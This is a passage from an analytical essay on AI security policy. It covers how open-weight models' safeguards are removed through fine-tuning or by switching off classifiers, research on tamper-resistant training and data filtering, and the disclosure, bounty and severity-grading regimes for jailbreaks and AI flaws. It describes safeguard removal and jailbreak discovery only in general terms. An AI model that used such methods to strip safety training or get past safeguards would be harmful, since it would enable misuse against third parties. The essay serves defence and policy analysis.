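| 24 | 63 | 8,100 | 1,000 | 24,000 |
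| 60 | 1 | 8,600 | 1,000 | 60,000 |

The companies' total levels off below 8,700, while the attackers' total grows by 1,000 every month. Faster patching would reduce the companies' total but would not affect the attackers' total.

Real curves would be less clean. Some companies never update, and the attackers' line may rise as more people download the old version, or fall as they switch to a better one. Schneier took some comfort in people eventually replacing old systems, but an attacker who replaces an old model will probably choose a more capable one.

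Attackers use open-weight models. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a tool running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026.

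### How easily safeguards come off

Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as the safety classifiers that screen a hosted model's traffic. A developer can publish a classifier alongside open weights, but users can easily switch it off, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes.

Other safeguards come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who reversed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost at a few thousand dollars for a much more capable model that the Chinese developer Zhipu released in 2026.

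Most attackers don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because one skilled team can do it and upload the result for anybody to run. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. These uploads resemble Schneier's Phase 4, the release of an attack tool.

People also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which small, apparently harmless fine-tuning did this, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage. So a company that installs corrected weights may weaken the correction when it repeats its own fine-tuning.

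### Training a model to resist tampering

If nobody can repair a model after release, its protections must be in the weights beforehand and survive any changes the holder makes. Researchers have tried to add such protections to finished models through further training. Many of their methods are forms of "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from the model.

Defences against hostile fine-tuning have performed poorly. Bengio and colleagues found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse unlearning. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general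 knowledge and fluency.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers run the tests. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes this to researchers using different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, and offers a common set of tests. A team that evaluates its own defence also chooses which attacks to try, but real attackers are not limited to those.

Work cited in *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper on training data, suggests that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities without removing them. If so, unlearning mostly hides knowledge, and a little more training brings it back.

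### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used all the data for one model, and for others they first removed documents on that biology.

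The filtering had up to two stages. A keyword list let through more than 90% of documents, and a small classifier then screened the rest, using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword list flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer would get 46% of the questions right, so the researchers removed those that other models could guess from the options alone and added a second test in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

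The researchers then attacked their own models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only by later training. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text, even with no hostile purpose, quickly undid another defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles how a model internally processes harmful material. The same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the biology.

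However, 10,000 steps is not a big obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They think good training data may be the main obstacle. The biology dataset and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need, and one attacker who assembled enough could share the resulting model with everyone else.

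Filtering also did not stop models from answering well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. That is a fair answer for single facts, but it is less convincing for a long project that requires combining many sources. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested large models on this directly.

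The experiment used small models without the training that turns a model into a useful assistant, and it measured only answers to multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering also appears to work for specialised knowledge but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Cyberattacks may be the hardest case, because the knowledge needed to break into software overlaps with what is needed to write and defend it. Removing that knowledge would make the model much worse at programming, which is one of its main uses.

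### The case for releasing weights anyway

Open weights let outsiders look for flaws and repair them. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Hosted models get some of the benefit too, since their providers frequently adopt techniques that researchers developed on open models, according to Bengio and colleagues. An outsider's repair, like the developer's, protects only those who install it. But for flaws that harm the user, an outsider's repair may come sooner, and it can come even if the developer has lost interest.

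Gomes argues that restricting open weights misses the underlying weakness, which is fine-tuning. Many providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers used OpenAI's service to undermine the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* replies that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public. The published costs don't support that very well, since the figure for Llama 2 was $200, although the models differed in size and the 20 cents did not cover the provider's hardware. The paper's other point, that the removal is irreversible once weights are public, is stronger, because the provider of a hosted model can inspect the training data that customers submit, close an account or withdraw the fine-tuning service.

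Restricting the release of weights also has drawbacks. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the chips that AI models need. Organisations elsewhere can download a small model and run it locally, or send their data to a foreign provider. Gomes fears that restrictions would increase dependence on foreign providers and push people towards unsupervised channels. As evidence he offers chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade bans, but the survey concerned public AI tools at work, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if developers stopped releasing powerful weights.

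The danger a release adds depends on what attackers already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this added danger marginal risk, the increase beyond the risk from existing models and other technologies. If all 1,000 attackers in the table above could do the same thing with another model, the flawed release would add no risk. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended preparing to act as capabilities grew.

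According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

Developers can also misjudge risk when they consider only the marginal risk of each release. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up even if each looks acceptable. Ten releases that each raised the danger by 5% would together raise it by 63%. Because nobody can recall the earlier models, each release permanently raises the baseline for judging the next.

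### Before release, and outside the model

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before the first download, so testing before release matters more than it does for a hosted model. The tests should cover what the model can do after an attacker has fine-tuned it, since testing the published version only shows how it behaves with its safeguards intact. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for misuse before release. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no published test of this kind for any other leading open-weight model. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because it lacks the controls available for a hosted model.

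Staged release gives the developer time to find flaws while it can still fix them. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) took this approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first had selected security partners test the model, then widened access and offered a hosted version, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI helped to write. During the hosted stage, the window of exposure is short because the developer can patch the model itself. Once the weights are out, any flaw that the testers missed stays in every copy. Özcan and colleagues would therefore require evidence of safety before each further step towards openness, so some models might never become fully open.

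The remaining defences protect whatever an attacker would use the model against. Tse and colleagues mention compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop a biological attack whichever model helped plan it. The equivalent for cyberattacks is patching vulnerable software, because an exploit doesn't work on a machine patched against it. This can lower the attackers' curve without changing their copies of the model, but only as fast as people install updates.

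## Who should be told of an AI flaw, and when

Schneier defended full disclosure, but he thought that people who find vulnerabilities have duties too. In his 2001 essay, he told them not to publish mainly to sow fear, which rules out claims without real evidence. He said they should warn the vendor that they will publish in a few weeks, then keep to that date. He also called it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to hand out easy-to-use attack tools.

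As an exception, Schneier also thought it wrong to publish a vulnerability in a critical system, such as air traffic control, if nobody could easily fix it and an attack would cause serious harm.

The firm disclosure date was a response to CERT, which had sometimes given vendors years before publishing a flaw. By 2001 CERT allowed 45 days, and Microsoft was proposing 30. But CERT told its paying subscribers about flaws immediately, and Schneier saw problems with creating a special group of insiders.

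The rule against tools still allowed researchers to publish demonstration code. Without such code, Schneier argued, a vendor could dismiss a flaw as theoretical, and nobody could check that the patch worked. His example was Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in HDCP, Intel's video encryption system, but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the flaw theoretical and maintained that the system was secure, so potential buyers had to trust either Ferguson or Intel.

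This compromise works badly for jailbreaks because the text that proves the flaw is often also what an attacker would use. A finder can give the developer the full text and the public only a description, but that leaves the public in the same position as Intel's customers.

### When publication helps the defender

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked why openness works in software security and whether the same reasoning applies to AI research. Their argument for disclosing software vulnerabilities has three premises:

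1. Attackers would probably learn of the flaw anyway, since finding a vulnerability is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.
2. A full fix exists. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the vulnerability completely.
3. The fix spreads cheaply, through automatic updates or a change to a website.

If all three hold, publication gives attackers little and defenders a lot, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare the patch.

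In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks by hand, so most building owners could do little about the flaw. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research that people could misuse, for example to generate text for disinformation or clone voices for fraud. They tentatively concluded that publishing such research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases. The table extends their premises to flaws in the models themselves.

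| Premise | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Weak safeguard in released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would learn of it anyway | Likely for a simple jailbreak, less so for one that took experts days | Likely, since anyone can test a private copy unobserved |
| A full fix exists | Partly: the provider can block the technique, but variants may work | Not for copies already downloaded |
| The fix spreads cheaply | Yes, to every user at once | No, since attackers keep the old copy |

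The first premise is the hardest to judge. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions research in which combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of four leading models. Attackers can presumably find those too, so keeping them secret achieves little. Attackers are less likely to find a jailbreak that took specialists a week. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps attackers who can use a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Almost everyone is in that position when a jailbreak is hard to find but can be copied and pasted.

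Researchers also sometimes excuse publication by arguing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

There is a strong case for telling the developer of a hosted model about a flaw first, because the developer's fix protects every user at once. The case for publishing the text of a working attack afterwards is much weaker, since someone could adapt it to get past the fix.

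Whether to publicly announce a flaw in released weights depends on whom the flaw would harm. If strangers can make a model reveal a company's customer records, the company needs to know. The developer often has no list of users, so a public announcement may be the only way to warn them. If the flaw is a weak safeguard, a detailed announcement mainly helps attackers, and Schneier's exception for systems that nobody can easily fix seems to apply. The exception matters less when the method is already widely known, such as fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals.

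Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a similar exception. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, lets the nonprofit withhold details that would mainly benefit malicious actors, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch.

### From vulnerabilities to flaws

Many failures of AI models involve no attacker. A model may treat one group of people unfairly or encourage a user's delusions, and neither is a vulnerability in the usual sense. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a reporting process for flaws, which they defined as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope.

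Some have argued that procedures for reporting software flaws don't suit AI models well, because people expect a model to make some mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one spam email that gets through, and even thousands may only mean that the filter needs more training data. But a repeatable way to get any email through is worth reporting. Between these extremes, a reporter can choose examples that make a sound system look bad, and a vendor can reject a valid complaint by saying the system is within its normal error rate. Users of hosted models also often can't see which version they are using, and once the provider has changed it, nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem.

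Under the proposal, the developer first publishes an extended model card, a document stating the model's purpose and limits. Someone who finds behaviour that contradicts the card submits a report, and an automated process helps reproduce the behaviour. An independent panel settles disputes. The scope can also grow to include common uses the developer did not foresee. Otherwise, a developer could avoid reports by writing a narrow card.

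The timing of disclosure also depends on the kind of flaw. Transluce usually tells the developer first about a security vulnerability, which by its definition has a feasible technical fix, and generally publishes within 60 days. For behavioural flaws such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. An embargo is useful because it gives the developer time to fix the flaw. If no fix is coming and attackers would gain nothing from the news, waiting only keeps users from choosing a safer product.

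Jailbreaks don't fit neatly into either category. Transluce treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but providers can usually repair them only in part.

### One flaw, many windows

A flaw may affect many companies' models at once. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, showed that someone watching the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot can often tell what the conversation is about from the size and timing of the data packets. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they projected that an eavesdropper could pick out 5 to 20% of the conversations on a chosen topic with no false alarms, even if only one in 10,000 was on that topic. The leak occurs because providers commonly send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so the discovery opened a separate window of exposure at each provider.

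McDonald and Bar Or notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. McDonald and Bar Or published in November, about five months after the first notice.

A strict deadline would have exposed some of the providers that were working on a repair. CERT's 45 days would have run out by mid-August and Transluce's 60 days by the end of August, in both cases before Mistral and Microsoft had finished. (Transluce does allow an extension for a developer that is making a good-faith effort.)

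Invented numbers can illustrate how much the five-month wait reduced exposure. Suppose five attackers know of the flaw before publication and 500 afterwards, and count two months of exposure each for OpenAI and xAI, three for Mistral and four for Microsoft. If the flaw is published after five months, the four providers' total is 5 × 11 = 55 attacker-months. If it is published after one month and repairs are no faster, the total is 5 × 4 + 500 × 7 = 3,520. But a single provider that refuses to act accumulates 5 × 5 + 500 × 7 = 3,525 attacker-months in the first year, even with the five-month wait. Publication then makes that provider's users less safe unless it shames the provider into acting or persuades the users to leave.

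Even the fixes gave only partial protection. Adding random padding to the data, a common remedy, lowered the attack's score in one test from 97.5% to just 92.9%, where 100% is perfect detection. McDonald and Bar Or thought the remaining risk was probably no longer practical with current techniques.

They had Microsoft's security response centre to help them contact the other companies, but an independent researcher has to find the right form or address at each one. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only the CERT and Google forms asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients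 said they needed this information to decide which reports were urgent.

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, then built a single form to serve many recipients. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on two companies' models. The researcher first states on the form whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which further questions appear, only six of which are compulsory. When the researcher names the affected models, FLARE-AI suggests their developers and relevant security agencies, coordinators and databases. The researcher chooses which of these to notify, and they all receive the same machine-readable report. The researcher can also download the report and send it privately.

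If a report involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of sending the report through the system, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

Sending one report to everyone should shorten Phase 2 at companies that would otherwise hear late or never. But it also means more people could leak a working jailbreak before the slowest company has repaired it. Schneier raised the same concern about insiders. FLARE-AI reduces one source of that risk by not storing reports centrally. It can't make a company reply, and Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

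### The dispute over secrecy

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that make AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among the companies that provide the models, only 8% had no channel. But companies with a channel may still not accept reports of jailbreaks. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three treated them as eligible.

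Companies gave reasons for excluding jailbreaks and other AI problems. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible. OpenAI wrote that some model problems "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta mentioned results that nobody could reproduce consistently. Google's first reason makes sense for a rude answer that only the person who asked for it will see, but little sense for instructions that help someone attack others.

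Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that repairs must be slow, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support their point about speed, although variants still got through. A company can reasonably say that it will never block every jailbreak, but that is a poor reason to refuse a report that would let it block a dangerous technique today.

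Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system. But researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss jailbreaks, even repaired ones, outside the programme without the company's consent.

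Developers have reasons to keep flaws confidential. Early publication could give attackers a working jailbreak, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge, and other parties sometimes ask for secrecy. An Anthropic spokesperson told Techzine that the organisations with access to its restricted Mythos model had asked to keep their findings confidential because they feared becoming targets. Anthropic later loosened the terms so that the organisations could share those findings with other companies, regulators and the public.

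These reasons justify an embargo, and perhaps permanent secrecy about the exact wording of a jailbreak, but not hiding that the jailbreak existed or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. The current agreements don't make clear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell one company about it after reporting it to another. This is in tension with Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, which argued that developers need a way to tell one another about significant risks and remedies.

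Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. They like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing, so they have a motive to underrate a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may lead companies to ignore reports altogether, because a written record of a risk could help someone prove negligence. The evidence for this is thin. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply, but disorganisation would explain that just as well. Both authors also have a stake, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

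The claim that no safe route exists outside the bounties goes too far. In May 2026 Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from its bounty for ordinary security flaws, but it gave an email address for reporting them, though no deadline. Researchers who found ordinary security flaws had to wait for written confirmation from Anthropic before telling anyone else, although they could report similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic has more freedom when it finds flaws in other makers' software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* allows it to publish details sooner if this would help defenders against attacks in progress.

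After the government intervened over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the date with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing. Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical weapons remained closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since they consider the danger from those weapons at least as serious. Another possible reason is that defenders can patch software against a published cyberattack but have no comparable remedy for a published weapon recipe.

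Rewards for reporting flaws have changed more recently than the secrecy around them. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the top payout in its bug bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A large reward may attract more researchers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to warn a second company or the public.

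### Grading a jailbreak

Developers, researchers and officials need to agree on how bad a jailbreak is before they can agree on how fast to act. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

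The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain it. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise the scores add up to a provisional level, which the grader may not lower but may raise for reasons such as a single very dangerous output or the lack of any fix in the near future.

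Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same discovery today would give attackers no gain, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed four axes of its own in June 2026. They cover jailbreaks in any field and have no numerical scores.

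| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger beyond what attackers can already do | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests or tasks | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task | No separate axis | Depth |
| Effort needed to mount an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

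Depth would have been useful in the Fable 5 dispute, since a jailbreak that works for single questions may not yet work for longer attacks. On Anthropic's scale, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would probably have scored zero if Anthropic was right about what other public models could do, and much higher if officials were right. The scale would have narrowed the argument to what those models could do, which an outside tester could check, but it would not have settled who was right.

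The scale measures the height of Schneier's curve at one moment. Discoverability is lowest while a trusted reporter keeps the jailbreak secret and highest once it is public, so publication can raise the level, just as danger rises in Phase 3. The scale mostly leaves out how long the danger lasts, although graders can raise the level when no fix is near. Comparing a jailbreak only with tools already available also has the weakness that Tse and colleagues saw in marginal risk, which is that each new jailbreak looks less serious as more models become dangerous.

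### A government office or an independent clearinghouse

CNAS wants the US government to receive reports of jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, would run the process with the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, try them on other companies' models, grade the danger and decide when to tell the public. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Depending on the grade, the response could range from patching the model to limiting access to verified users or withdrawing it.

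Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT. It would accept reports all year, check submitters' identities and grade every jailbreak by the same published criteria. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the developers, and release each company's repair times.

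A government office could act against a company that refuses to repair a dangerous flaw, and it may know which attackers are active. But the National Security Agency also exploits vulnerabilities to gather intelligence, so researchers might doubt that it would always want a flaw repaired, and foreign researchers and developers would have more reason to doubt it. A clearinghouse would avoid that conflict of interest but would depend on money and cooperation from the companies it grades. It would also need a firm deadline, since vendors felt no urgency when CERT waited for a fix before publishing.

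Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic has promised selected government partners earlier access to some future models. With that access, officials could look for flaws before release, and a clearinghouse could handle reports afterwards. In the Fable 5 case, a clearinghouse could have given Anthropic and the White House the same test results at the same time.

A clearinghouse could also confirm that a jailbreak works without publishing it. After reproducing the jailbreak, its staff could announce how serious it was and when the developer had learned of it, but keep the text secret. The developer could not then dismiss the flaw as theoretical, as Intel did, and attackers would have no text to copy. The announcement might still encourage attackers to look for the jailbreak, so the staff would have to give the developer time to fix the flaw before announcing anything.
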